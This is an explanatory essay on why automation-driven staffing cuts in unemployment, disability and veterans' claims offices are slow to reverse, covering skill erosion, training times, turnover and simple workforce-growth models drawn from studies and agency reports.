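# Why staffing cuts made for automation are hard to reverse

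## What does it mean to reverse a staffing cut made for automation?

A staffing cut made for automation removes posts because software does the work, or because managers expect it to. Benefit agencies, tax offices, payroll departments and insurers can make such cuts when software starts to decide their cases. Sometimes the software fails, as it did in Michigan's MiDAS fraud system and Australia's Robodebt scheme, and a court, a legislature or the agency itself wants people to decide the cases again. A rule requiring this can be restored within months, but replacing the trained staff may take years, partly because of the work they do.

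### One claim, from filing to appeal

In one example, a Colorado employer lowers a worker's pay from $35 an hour to $25 and calls the change permanent. She quits within a week and claims unemployment insurance, which pays people who lose work through no fault of their own. The example is slightly adapted from *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study carried out with Colorado's labor department. To receive benefits after a pay cut, she must show that it was unreasonable and that she objected to it.

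At intake, the office records her claim, checks that she earned enough to qualify, and notifies the employer. Most of this is matching records and doing arithmetic. But she quit her job, so someone has to find out why.

An assessor is a trained person who gathers and weighs the facts of a case, and an adjudicator is an official with legal authority to decide it. In American unemployment offices, one adjudicator commonly does both jobs. Under the 2012 revision of the U.S. Department of Labor's handbook for reviewing these decisions, the unemployment agency must find the facts and may not pass that duty to the worker or the employer. When a worker quits, the adjudicator has to establish why she left on that day, what the working conditions were, and what she did to fix the problem first. Workers often give a long list of grievances, and the adjudicator has to find the one that made them leave.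 If an employer answers only "no protest", the adjudicator must ask again, because the employer may still have relevant facts.

Suppose the employer replies that she accepted the new rate, and she denies it. The adjudicator lets each side respond to the other, looks for payroll records or messages, and considers whether colleagues took the same cut and whether the firm was in trouble. Eventually the adjudicator has to choose which account to believe.

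The adjudicator issues a determination, a formal decision that the losing side can appeal. It must set out in writing the facts that settled the case, the reasons (including why one account was more credible), the section of law and how to appeal. On appeal, another adjudicator reviews the evidence and the law. In Nevada, where these officials are called appeals referees, the backlog had passed 40,000 cases by 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). Carl Stanfield, the agency's information chief, said the work needs "very specialized individuals who have knowledge of the law" and did not attribute the backlog simply to a lack of manpower.

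The federal scoring system shows that the difficulty lies more in gathering evidence and applying the law than in writing the notice. Each quarter, reviewers take a sample of determinations and score each one out of 100: 45 points for evidence, 45 for applying the law correctly and 10 for the written notice. A determination needs 95 to pass. If an important fact from the worker is missing and the adjudicator didn't properly try to get it, the determination loses 5 points for evidence and another 15 because reviewers can't tell whether the law was applied correctly. It fails with 80, while a determination with a slightly muddled notice still passes with 95.

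### What the rulebook leaves out, and what software can take over

Much of an adjudicator's skill lies in knowing when the facts are sufficient. Federal standards require a proper investigation, but the U.S. Department of Labor's *ET Handbook 301* (2005) also warns against one so exhaustive that it delays payment. No manual can specify in advance how much investigation each case needs, whether a particular pay cut was "unreasonable", or which of two people is telling the truth. Afane and colleagues repeat the story of a California claims processor who kept passing questions to senior colleagues, explaining that he had "only been here 17 years". The anecdote suggests that part of the knowledge is knowing whom to ask, which a staffing chart doesn't show.

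Software has long done some of this work. In auto-adjudication, software issues a determination without a person deciding the case. The U.S. Department of Labor already had guidelines for judging such determinations in 2005, and by 2012 some states used auto-adjudication for limited issues, such as whether a claimant was available for work. Federal rules allowed it only when the facts permitted a single conclusion. Otherwise, an adjudicator had to step in.

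States are applying newer AI to more steps of the process. New Hampshire is testing an assistant that collects fuller information at intake. In Nevada's plan, software reads the transcript of an appeal hearing and drafts a ruling within five minutes, and an employee then checks the draft. An employee takes about three hours to do the software's part of the job, The Nevada Independent reported. The rollout was late because the tool was less accurate than the agency wanted, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The check counts as human review only if the employee examines the case and has the power and the time to decide it differently from the software. An employee who has ten minutes for work that used to take three hours has the power but probably lacks the time.

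Afane and colleagues gave four AI systems 250 questions on Colorado law, after removing facts needed for a decision from just over half of them. The systems were right 84 to 90% of the time on complete cases, but on incomplete ones they withheld a decision only 15% of the time on average. Stricter instructions raised the rate at which one system, GPT 5.2, withheld a decision on incomplete cases from 30% to 90%, but lowered its accuracy on complete ones from 85% to 68%. The researchers then split the task into stages, in which the software listed the legal requirements, checked each against the facts, and reviewed that check before deciding anything. This method scored 89% on both kinds of case.

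The test used models that have since been replaced by newer ones, and it left facts out, whereas evidence in real files is more often ambiguous than absent. Still, a change of method removed most of a severe weakness in the study, which is a reason to doubt any fixed line between steps that software can and cannot do.

### Rule, headcount, competence

To reverse a staffing cut made for automation, an organization has to restore three things: the rule that a person makes the decision, the number of staff, and their competence. These can return at very different times, as the example of a hypothetical office shows.

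The office receives 1,000 disputed claims a week, and its 50 adjudicators decide 20 each. Management installs software and cuts 40 posts. The software is later found to have been denying valid claims. Three months after that, a new law requires a person to decide every case. Getting the money and recruiting staff take another year, and then 40 trainees start on the same day. They need a year to reach full speed. During that year they work at half speed on average, and the ten remaining adjudicators spend half their time teaching them.

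| Months after the failure comes to light | What returns | Decisions per week from then on | Claims waiting at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The rule | 200 | 0 |
| 15 | The headcount | 500 | 41,600 |
| 27 | Competence | 1,000 | 67,600 |

The rule and the competence return two years apart. After both return, the office still has a backlog of 67,600 people. It decides only as many claims as arrive, so the backlog won't shrink until the office finds extra capacity.

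California's unemployment agency, the Employment Development Department (EDD), had a dip like the one in the middle of the example when it quickly hired and reassigned staff to handle pandemic claims in 2020. The governor sent in a team led by Richardson and Pahlka, and its report, *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* (2020), found that output on key tasks had fallen despite the added people. Claims work had an 800-page training manual and took six months to learn, and the agency had taken experienced staff off claims to teach it. In the unit that recalculates benefits, staff rose from 42 to 557 between January and August, but the newcomers had no work they could do because the entry-level queue was empty.

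California's Legislative Analyst's Office, in *Overseeing Improvements at EDD During COVID 19* (2020), found this account generally consistent with its own understanding. But EDD was hiring to meet a surge rather than to reverse a cut, and it had to train people remotely in groups of up to 180. Rebuilding under less pressure should go better. Richardson and Pahlka also thought new staff could speed up simpler jobs such as sorting mail, and advised EDD to move recruits from the call center to that work. The episode still shows that a unit's headcount can rise more than tenfold while its useful capacity stays flat or drops.

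### What "hard" means

A reversal can be measured in three ways. The first is the time from the decision to reverse until the rule, the headcount and the competence have each been restored. The second is the money spent on salaries and training, plus the work that experienced staff give up in order to teach. Richardson and Pahlka advised EDD to bar new hires from overtime for three months, because their extra hours only made work for experienced colleagues. The third is the quality of decisions in the meantime, which an agency can track through federal-style reviews or the share of appeals that succeed. All three are necessary because an agency can improve one at the expense of another. For example, it can appear to finish a reversal early by letting trainees decide cases before they are ready.

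The argument that these cuts are hard to reverse then rests on four premises:

1. A cut takes weeks.
2. Rebuilding takes much longer.
3. The need to rebuild often shows only after the cut.
4. Harm accumulates in between.

If all four hold, cutting too many staff is harder to correct than keeping too many. An agency that keeps staff it turns out not to need pays some extra salaries and can still cut later, but if it cuts staff it turns out to need, it cannot restore them as quickly as it cut them.

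The claim that a cut takes weeks is the least troublesome, although an office that shrinks by not replacing people who leave may take years. The timing of the need for the lost staff is more open to dispute. EDD is a fair example of a need that appears late. In its reply to the governor, EDD (2020) explained that it had entered the year with staffing for 3.9% unemployment and was unprepared for March. But an agency can find many of its software's faults before it cuts staff if it runs the software beside its adjudicators on the same cases for long enough. Such a trial may not reveal the need created by a later recession or change in the law.

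When staff cannot keep up with manual work, the growing backlog harms claimants. EDD could process at most 2,400 claims a day by hand in 2019 and 2020. By September 2020, more than 20,000 a day needed manual work, and the backlog grew by at least 10,000 a day. A faulty system that keeps running causes a different harm, because each wrong determination can make someone lose their benefits or leave them with a debt they do not owe.

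The argument depends mostly on the remaining claim, that rebuilding is slow. Five causes could explain it. Skill erosion means that people lose the ability to do a task, or never acquire it, because software does it for them. A long time to proficiency, counted from hiring until a person decides cases alone at normal speed and quality, delays the benefit of every new post. A cut lowers the budget baseline, the funding level from which next year's budget is negotiated, so the agency has to win the old money back as if it were new. The manual fallback, meaning the procedures, records, tools and authority needed to work without the software, can decay once nobody uses it. Supplier dependence means that an agency cannot change, leave or replace a system without the firm that provides it.

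### Why the posts went in the first place

Some employers cut jobs because the software works, some because they expect it to work, and some for unrelated reasons at about the time the software arrives. Each kind of cut requires different evidence.

To show that software works, an agency needs to compare the software's decisions with those of trained people on similar cases, including incomplete and disputed ones. The Colorado test shows that an 85% score on complete files would not be enough. If the agency has good evidence of this kind, it would have a case for reversing the cut later only if the law, the incoming claims, or the system itself changed.

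An agency that cuts staff because it expects automation to do their work is relying on a forecast, so it runs the greatest risk of wanting the people back. Such cuts seem to be common in business. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) drew that conclusion in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance* from a survey of executives. Tom's Hardware reported that more than 1,000 took part in December 2025. A separate Gartner survey covered 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Angelo (2026) reported that 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, but that the reductions did not correlate with higher returns on investment. Both surveys rely on executives' own accounts, and neither looks specifically at offices that decide claims.

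If a staffing cut only coincided with automation, a slow recovery is poor evidence about automation. Fortune (2026) judged that 14,000 job losses at Amazon and 1,700 at the chip-equipment maker ASML did not appear to be due directly to AI, and S&P Global concluded that AI alone could not explain recent job cuts. The cause can also be unclear in public agencies. The Century Foundation describes states turning to AI for unemployment claims while federal funding shrinks. If a state loses adjudicators during such a period, the software and the lost funding are both plausible causes, and scrapping the software would not restore the funding.

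### When the posts should stay gone

Reversal is not always desirable, because software may decide better than the people it replaced. In 2020, for example, California's EDD sent large numbers of claims to staff for identity checks, mainly to catch impostors. Of 183,167 cases in its identity database from May to July, staff judged 804 to be impostors, less than half of one percent. The appeals board overturned 53% of the identity decisions that claimants appealed in the first half of that year.

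Richardson and Pahlka recommended replacing the manual process with automatic verification, and estimated that this would raise the share of claims needing no manual work from about 60% to 91%. The 53% figure overstates the error rate among all identity decisions, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. Fraudsters could also easily pass the existing automatic process, so the recommendation depended on a better one. Still, the manual checks delayed a great many honest claimants and caught few frauds. Putting more people back on those checks would have restored the rule, the headcount and even the competence, but left claimants worse off.

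## How do people lose a skill that software exercises for them?

People can lose a skill even in an office that keeps all its staff. A Finnish accounting firm discovered this after 2015, when it switched off a program that had done one difficult job for years. The accountants responsible for that job still worked there, but they could no longer do it properly by hand.

### The accountants who forgot

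The firm, which researchers call AccComp to protect its identity, had nearly 1,000 employees and did accounting for other companies. Some of that work involved fixed assets such as buildings, machinery and cars, which lose value over time. In Finland, a company's accounts and its tax return can show different amounts for this loss of value. An accountant has to track the difference and allocate it correctly, or the books gradually stop matching. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the job mostly by doing it.

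The program took over the calculations. Accountants typed in what each asset had cost and how to write it off, and the program produced a finished tax form. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the program was in use for over a decade, while *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reports seven years, from 2008 to 2015. Managers then decided to have one accounting system for the whole firm and chose a general one with no functions specific to fixed assets.

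Some months after the switch, the tax agency and the firm's clients began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences, because the old program had always done so automatically and the accountants had not known that the step existed. One of them recalled that the people planning the new system had decided to leave out a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the allocation function. The employee responsible for keeping the team's knowledge up to date had left soon after the decision to drop the old program.

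To regain their skills, the accountants worked backwards from the old program's results. They opened old client files in the program, compared its figures with their own and copied its tax form into Excel. They also studied the law, took Chamber of Commerce courses, solved example cases together and wrote manuals. For the hardest cases, the firm bought advice from the old program's supplier. The accountants' skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the switch.

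These accountants lost their skill while AccComp still employed them. A benefit agency could likewise lose its adjudicators' skill by moving them to other duties. Reversing the cut by moving them back would then restore the headcount at once, but not the skill.

This evidence is thin, though, and comes from one firm. Only three of the people interviewed for the 2018 study had used both systems, and the 2023 paper rests on four employees who had experienced the loss themselves. The researchers relied on what people remembered, and nobody tested the accountants' skills. The errors are better evidence than the recollections because outsiders noticed that the figures did not match.

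### How reliance feeds on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues used their interviews to build a model of how people lose a skill. It begins with a burdensome task, which people can make easier in two ways. They can do the work attentively, following each step, keeping up with the rules and checking the results. This is slow at first, but practice builds skill, which makes the task easier. Or they can rely on software, which makes the task easier immediately.

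If the software works well, people see no errors and stop worrying about them. They pay less attention to the steps, the rules and the results, and their skill declines. The task becomes harder for them to do by hand, which gives them another reason to leave it to the software. One AccComp accountant often tuned out during training sessions because she expected the program to handle any new rules. Another pasted the program's suggested wording into her replies to the tax agency.

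Managers can make the loss worse by neglecting their staff's skills. AccComp got more done with the same staff and saw no harm, so it had no obvious business reason to pay for practice. It encouraged most of its accountants to attend outside training but did not require it, and it never assessed their fixed-asset skills. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues expect less of this neglect where outsiders insist on professional standards, as in hospitals.

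Software that explains its work may not prevent the loss of skill. Accountants at AccComp rarely used the function that showed the logic behind their program's calculations. The researchers concluded that the function may even have increased reliance on the software, because the accountants knew they could look up an explanation if they needed one.

The researchers built the model from AccComp, so its fit there is expected. Other accountants who reviewed the model found it relevant to their own work, which is mild support for it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say when the skills were lost during the years of using the software.

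### Forgetting, never learning and failing to notice

One of the AccComp accountants had managed fixed assets by hand before the program arrived, but forgot how. Another had always used the program, so she never learned to do the work by hand. Neither could tell that an allocation was missing, because spotting an error requires some idea of what a correct result contains.

Auditors face similar risks. For *AI Use in Auditing* (2025), Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, most of them partners, managers and auditors at audit firms. They count both forgetting a skill and never learning it as deskilling, and they describe an "illusion of competence", in which people who finish a task easily with a tool wrongly believe they could do it themselves. They also cite Samiolo and colleagues (2023), who found that junior auditors need experience of low-value tasks before they can handle more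 valuable ones. The firms said they were limiting deskilling by restricting AI to narrow tasks, keeping its use optional and training junior staff. The interviews could not establish whether these precautions work.

In a claims office, each kind of loss would need a different remedy. An adjudicator who has forgotten how to investigate a resignation may need only a refresher and some practice. One who joined after the office adopted the software needs the full training. Failure to notice errors is the hardest to address, because an adjudicator may approve a determination without seeing that nobody questioned the employer, and the office then has no sign that anyone needs retraining.

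### Why the loss stays hidden

While software works, staff get correct results whether or not they understand them, so managers can't judge the staff's skill from the results. AccComp's managers learned what their accountants could do without the program only by taking it away.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about operators of industrial plants. Designers automate a process partly because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave people to do whatever they could not automate, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching a system in which almost nothing happens. When they have to take over, conditions are unusual, so they need more skill than normal operation required, but they have gone a long time without practice.

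More reliable automation makes skill loss worse because operators get fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators. She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it manually, and their successors would not have that experience.

Her argument applies only partly to claims. A plant operator may have minutes to act, but an adjudicator usually has time to look up the law or ask a colleague. If software settles only the clear cases, experienced adjudicators also keep practising on the disputed ones. Newcomers are worse off, because the software handles the easy cases they would otherwise learn from.

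### Which skills fade

"Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention" (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 publications on how well people perform a task after a period without practice. The loss grew with time, and after more than a year average performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, which would put a typical person below roughly nine in ten of those who had just finished training. Cognitive tasks suffered more than physical ones, and adjudication is mostly cognitive. But adjudicators may lose less than these results suggest, because most partly automated offices still give them some practice and many of them have years of experience.

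Airline pilots show a similar split between physical and cognitive skills. In "The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit" (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. An adjudicator's work is closer to these mental tasks than to handling the controls. The experiment had no comparison group of similar pilots who had never used automation, so it could not show how much of the trouble automation had caused.

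### The dispute over colonoscopy

A study of colonoscopies more directly compares the same professionals before and after AI. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

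The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained clear after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their work as they come to depend on AI.

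The drop may have other causes. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the heavier workload could have caused the drop (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objected that the researchers had not reported how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which strongly affects what they find. She also thought that differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after the adjustment.

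Some of the study's own figures are also reasons for caution. The five women among the doctors accounted for much of the change. Their detection rate fell by 15.1 percentage points, while that of the 14 men fell by 2.9, a drop that could be due to chance. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, slightly fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Deskilling could explain this, but so could a change in patients or working conditions that lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

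Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. If so, the doctors may have recovered quickly once they stopped expecting help, but the study did not include a period after the AI was permanently withdrawn.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

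| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients where necessary. So the inexperienced doctors had neither lost skill nor clearly gained any.

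This weakens the Polish result but does not disprove it. The trial used a different AI product and a different measure, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors had also not measurably improved with the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

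The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent after considering an observational study and a prospective trial with opposite results.

### Learning with AI

Experiments on learners are relevant to the accountant who never acquired the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, some of them with AI help. Those with AI help did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later quiz. The paper also reports a set of trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help improved immediate performance but reduced later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations.

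By contrast, in a study of 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an AI assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a supervised test taken without AI. Most of the gain remained a week later.

How people used the AI may explain some of the disagreement. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, engineers who delegated the work learned less than those who stayed engaged. Contractor and Reyes's participants gained most when they asked for explanations, while those who had the AI write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. But the participants chose how to use the AI, and those who chose explanations may have been more diligent people who would have learned more anyway.

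A new adjudicator who asks software to explain why a resignation counts as justified could learn faster than one who works without the software. But an adjudicator who only approves drafts the software has written, as in Nevada's plan for appeals, may learn little.

### When the loss matters less

People usually relearn a forgotten skill faster than they learned it the first time. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus demonstrated this in 1885 by memorising lists of meaningless syllables and relearning them later. After a month he could recall very little, but relearning a list took him about a fifth less time than learning it had. He tested only himself, and memorising syllables is very different from deciding benefit claims, but the general effect still gives an agency a reason to look for former adjudicators before it trains new ones. Staff who never learned the job will take as long to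 train as any other newcomer.

Some skills are not worth keeping. Drivers of automatic cars, to use an example from Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, no longer need to change gears by hand. People may also gain new skills as they lose old ones. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' 2018 paper cites Sayed, who found no deskilling among users of company-wide planning software, and Orellana, who found that people made up for weaker knowledge of the task with better knowledge of the system. That is a good exchange while the system stays in use, but knowing how to operate it is worth little if the agency has to switch it off.

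A skill is safe to lose if no one will have to use it again or answer for work that depends on it. AccComp's accountants remained legally responsible for tax reports they no longer understood. In a claims office, few people would miss the ability to calculate benefits by hand if the office had another reliable way to calculate them. Losing the ability to judge which of two people is telling the truth is riskier, because the law may again require an adjudicator to do it.

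None of these experiments tested claims adjudicators. The accountants are probably the closest comparison, but the evidence about them comes from a handful of interviews. An agency could get better evidence by having some adjudicators decide a sample of claims without the software and scoring their determinations the way federal reviewers already do. Repeating this every year would show whether scores were falling, and whether people hired after the software arrived did worse than colleagues who had once done the whole job themselves.

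## How long does it take to train new assessors and adjudicators?

If an office finds that too few of its staff can decide claims without software, it has to train more. In the American disability and veterans' programs, new staff take from about one year to more than two years to reach full speed, and formal lessons take up only part of that time.

### From the classroom to full speed

Social Security disability examiners are the best-documented example. They work for state offices that decide claims for the federal Social Security Administration (SSA), and they act as both assessor and adjudicator. They collect the medical evidence, sometimes thousands of pages for one claimant, judge how severe the condition is and work out what jobs the person could still do. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times at State Disability Determination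 Services* (2025), a new examiner typically trains for a year, and an office waits about two years for a gain in output. The Social Security Advisory Board (2025), a federal advisory body, says examiners need more than two years to become proficient.

At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), claims processors gather the evidence, and raters decide whether a veteran is entitled to compensation and how severe the disability is. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains these roles in *Veterans Benefits Administration Could Enhance Management of Claims Processor Training* (2021). A 2026 vacancy notice for a rater, reposted on usa.jobs, requires an eight-week training session, and raters at a higher pay grade must also hold a skills certificate. A remark in the VA Office of Inspector General's *Hiring of Claims Processors Generally Met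 Requirements* (2025) suggests that staff take about 10 to 12 months to become proficient, which would mean that raters do most of their learning after the course ends.

Course results can therefore make recruits look readier than they are. Under its June 2025 training plan, VA aims for all newly hired raters to complete their virtual and in-person training with at least 80% proficiency, GAO reports. VA could meet this goal without knowing how many of them can decide claims alone at normal speed.

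Unemployment claims work seems to take less time to learn. Richardson and Pahlka's team put it at six months in California in 2020. That figure covers claims work in general, and an adjudicator who has to settle disputed resignations probably needs longer.

Turnover varies more than training time. State offices lost an average of 19% of their disability examiners a year from 2019 to 2023, with a peak of 25% in 2022. The rate was 16% in 2024. VA lost only about 6% of its claims processors and raters a year. GAO's *Strategic Workforce Planning Needed to Address Human Capital Challenges* (2004) had already found that turnover among disability examiners was about twice that of federal employees doing similar work. Managers blame the difficulty of the job and state pay scales that group examiners with less skilled staff. Alaska's examiners earned as much as 25% less than those in other states,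 and a review of their pay grade that began in 2022 was still unfinished in November 2024.

### Trainees take up their teachers' time

The number of disability examiners barely changed between 2018 and 2023, but they decided a fifth fewer cases. In *Social Security Disability Claims Pending Determination*, Goss and Stephens (2024) of SSA's actuarial office attribute the drop to a change in the mix of trainees and experienced examiners. They count anyone in the first year of the job as a trainee.

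| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All examiners | 7,021 | 7,039 |
| Trainees | 296 | 1,340 |
| Trained examiners | 6,725 | 5,699 |
| Trained examiners not teaching | 6,627 | 5,252 |
| Cases decided | 3.79 million | 3.04 million |

Dividing the cases among the trained examiners who were not teaching gives 572 each in 2018 and 579 in 2023. By this measure, experienced examiners worked as fast as before, but there were fewer of them and more were teaching.

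Of the 1,375 trained examiners lost from casework, about 1,026 were lost because the trained workforce shrank and only about 349 because more examiners were teaching. Goss and Stephens did not measure how many people taught, so this split depends on their assumption of one teacher for every three trainees. Their calculation also treats trainees as deciding no cases. The Social Security Advisory Board warns that SSA's records may not define "trainee" consistently.

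Hiring in bursts gives experienced staff more training to do. When SSA lets a state office hire after a long freeze, the office often takes on a large class just when it has few experienced people left to teach it. In a 2022 survey of state offices, the median share of examiners in their first two years was 30.5%, with a range of 4.2% to 82%. Montana's office told auditors that it had lost more than 100 years of combined experience in 2022 and 2023. From 2019 to 2023, trainees made up 54% of its full-time examiners on average.

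An agency can use fewer experienced staff for training by making classes bigger, but recruits may learn less. In its *Statement for the Record* (2025), the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), a union that represents 320,000 VA employees, complains that VA now teaches new staff in web classes of 100 and wants a limit of 35. Before the pandemic, VA sent recruits on intensive courses lasting several weeks, with instructors who only taught and mentored. The union blames the new format for worse results and higher turnover, but it gives no figures, and the inspector general found that attrition among claims staff stayed steady from 2021 to 2023.

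High turnover does not always go with low output. Texas lost 27% of its disability examiners a year, yet it processed 378 claims per full-time work year, more than any other state. Vermont lost under 5% a year and processed 177. Turnover alone is therefore a poor explanation of why one office is slower than another, though the comparison doesn't show that turnover is harmless, because states may differ in their cases and in how they organise the work.

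### How fast an office can grow

A simple formula shows how training and turnover combine:

Trained staff next year = trained staff now × (1 − a + s × r)

A hypothetical office has 80 trained adjudicators left and wants 200. It loses 15% of them a year. It keeps one trainee for every two trained people, and 70% of trainees finish after a year, so training adds 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, a year. The trained staff therefore grows by 20% a year and reaches about 200 after five years.

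Growth stops when s × r equals a. With these numbers, that happens at about 0.21 trainees per trained person, or 17 trainees for the original 80 staff. An office that trains 17 people a year is only replacing the people who leave, though it may look as if it is rebuilding.

If training takes two years, nobody finishes in the first year and the office shrinks. Its growth after that depends on how many trainees it can teach at once. If it keeps taking one new trainee a year for every two trained people, it soon has nearly one trainee for each trained person. Halving the yearly intake would keep the teaching load about the same, but the office would hardly grow.

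| Years | One-year training | Two-year training, same intake | Two-year training, half the intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 96 | 68 | 68 |
| 2 | 115 | 86 | 72 |
| 3 | 138 | 97 | 73 |
| 4 | 166 | 112 | 75 |
| 5 | 199 | 129 | 76 |

Even the office with one-year training decides fewer claims at first. If one person teaches three trainees, as Goss and Stephens assume, and trainees decide no claims, then in the first year 13 of the 80 adjudicators teach and 67 decide claims. In the second year the office has 96 trained adjudicators, but 16 of them teach, which leaves 80 to decide claims, the same number as before the hiring began.

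More money would let the office hire more trainees. If it doubled r to one trainee per trained person and 70% still finished, it would have 192 trained staff after two years. But 27 of its 80 adjudicators would have to teach in the first year, leaving 53 to decide claims while the backlog grew. If crowded classes also halved the share who finished, the trained staff would grow no faster than with half as many trainees. However much the office spent, it would have no newly trained adjudicators until the end of the first year.

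The real disability offices had 0.24 trainees per trained examiner in 2023, about half the invented figure. With the 16% attrition of 2024 and 70% of trainees finishing, the formula gives growth of less than 1%. But the inspector general's count of experienced examiners rose by 8.5% in 2024, from 5,594 to 6,072, which is more than the formula gives even if every trainee had finished. This is most likely because the published attrition rate includes trainees who quit, whom the formula already counts through s. Trained examiners probably leave less often than the published rate suggests, so using that rate in the formula makes the forecast too low.

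The timing fits the model better. SSA and the state offices hired more people in 2023 than in previous years, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *SSA's Major Management and Performance Challenges in FY 2024*, so the number of experienced examiners rose about a year after the hiring. Attrition and tighter hiring in 2024 then lessened the effect.

A larger workforce may also take years to reduce a backlog. Goss and Stephens projected what would happen if the states added 20% more examiners between 2025 and 2029 and also kept their staff longer. The number of people waiting for a first decision would not start to fall until 2028, and by 2033 it would be 7% lower than in 2023. They assumed that new claims would rise by almost 18% over the decade, so part of the added capacity would go to handling those claims.

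VA's experience shows that a workforce is much easier to expand when turnover is low. With 6% attrition and 70% of trainees finishing, an agency needs only about nine trainees per 100 trained staff to keep its trained workforce steady. After a 2022 law extended benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances, VA set out to hire 2,520 claims processors and raters and hired 3,279. Its claims workforce, including trainees, grew by about 20% in a year. Funding increased headcount quickly, as it did when Britain hired more asylum caseworkers.

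How much competence VA gained is less clear. Claims processors who resigned in 2023 had typically served 10 months, and raters 12. The VA Office of Inspector General wrote that they left "just when they have gained proficiency" and concluded that the agency might not recover what it had spent on training them. But a hiring surge by itself shortens the typical service of those who resign, because more of the staff are new. The overall attrition rate did not rise.

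### Clearances, hiring rules and doctors

New staff also need permission to handle claims. VA applicants give fingerprints for a criminal-record check before they receive a formal offer. Claims staff hired under the 2022 law took an average of 51 days to go from accepting a tentative offer to starting work, against a recommended 26. VA shortened other steps with a special authority that let it skip the usual ranking of candidates, and the whole hiring process took about 59 days on average.

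The full background investigation can finish after a recruit starts work, so it need not delay training. However, Government Executive (2024) reported that VA had let staff who were not fully vetted handle sensitive personal information for extended periods. Ordinary hiring rules can cause a longer delay than security checks. In New Jersey, hiring a disability examiner typically takes nine months, and the year of training begins only after that.

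Since 2015, federal law has also required a medical or psychological consultant to review the medical part of every disability claim. The number of consultants fell by 13% between 2019 and 2023, and more than half of the offices in the 2022 survey said they had too few. An office short of consultants could double its examiners without doubling its determinations, because files would wait for a consultant's review. SSA responded with a national contract for consultants it could assign to states with shortages, and they began reviewing cases in early fiscal 2024.

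### When software takes the beginners' cases

If software decides the easy cases, a trainee's first file may involve conflicting accounts and a missing witness. The trainee takes longer over it, and an experienced colleague has to check more of the work. If this stretched training in the invented office from one year to two, and the number of trainees at any one time stayed the same, growth would eventually fall from 20% a year to about 2%.

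The closest evidence from claims work comes from VA, and it concerns how cases are routed, not automation. VA offices used to sort claims into three lanes, including a fast one for claims that raised few issues. New staff could start there while experienced colleagues took the harder claims. VA then introduced a national queue that sends claims to whichever office has room, and abandoned the lanes. The union AFGE says this deprived new staff of a form of on-the-job training, and it wants the fast lane back. AFGE has an interest in how its members' work is organised, and it does not compare how long people took to learn before and after the change.

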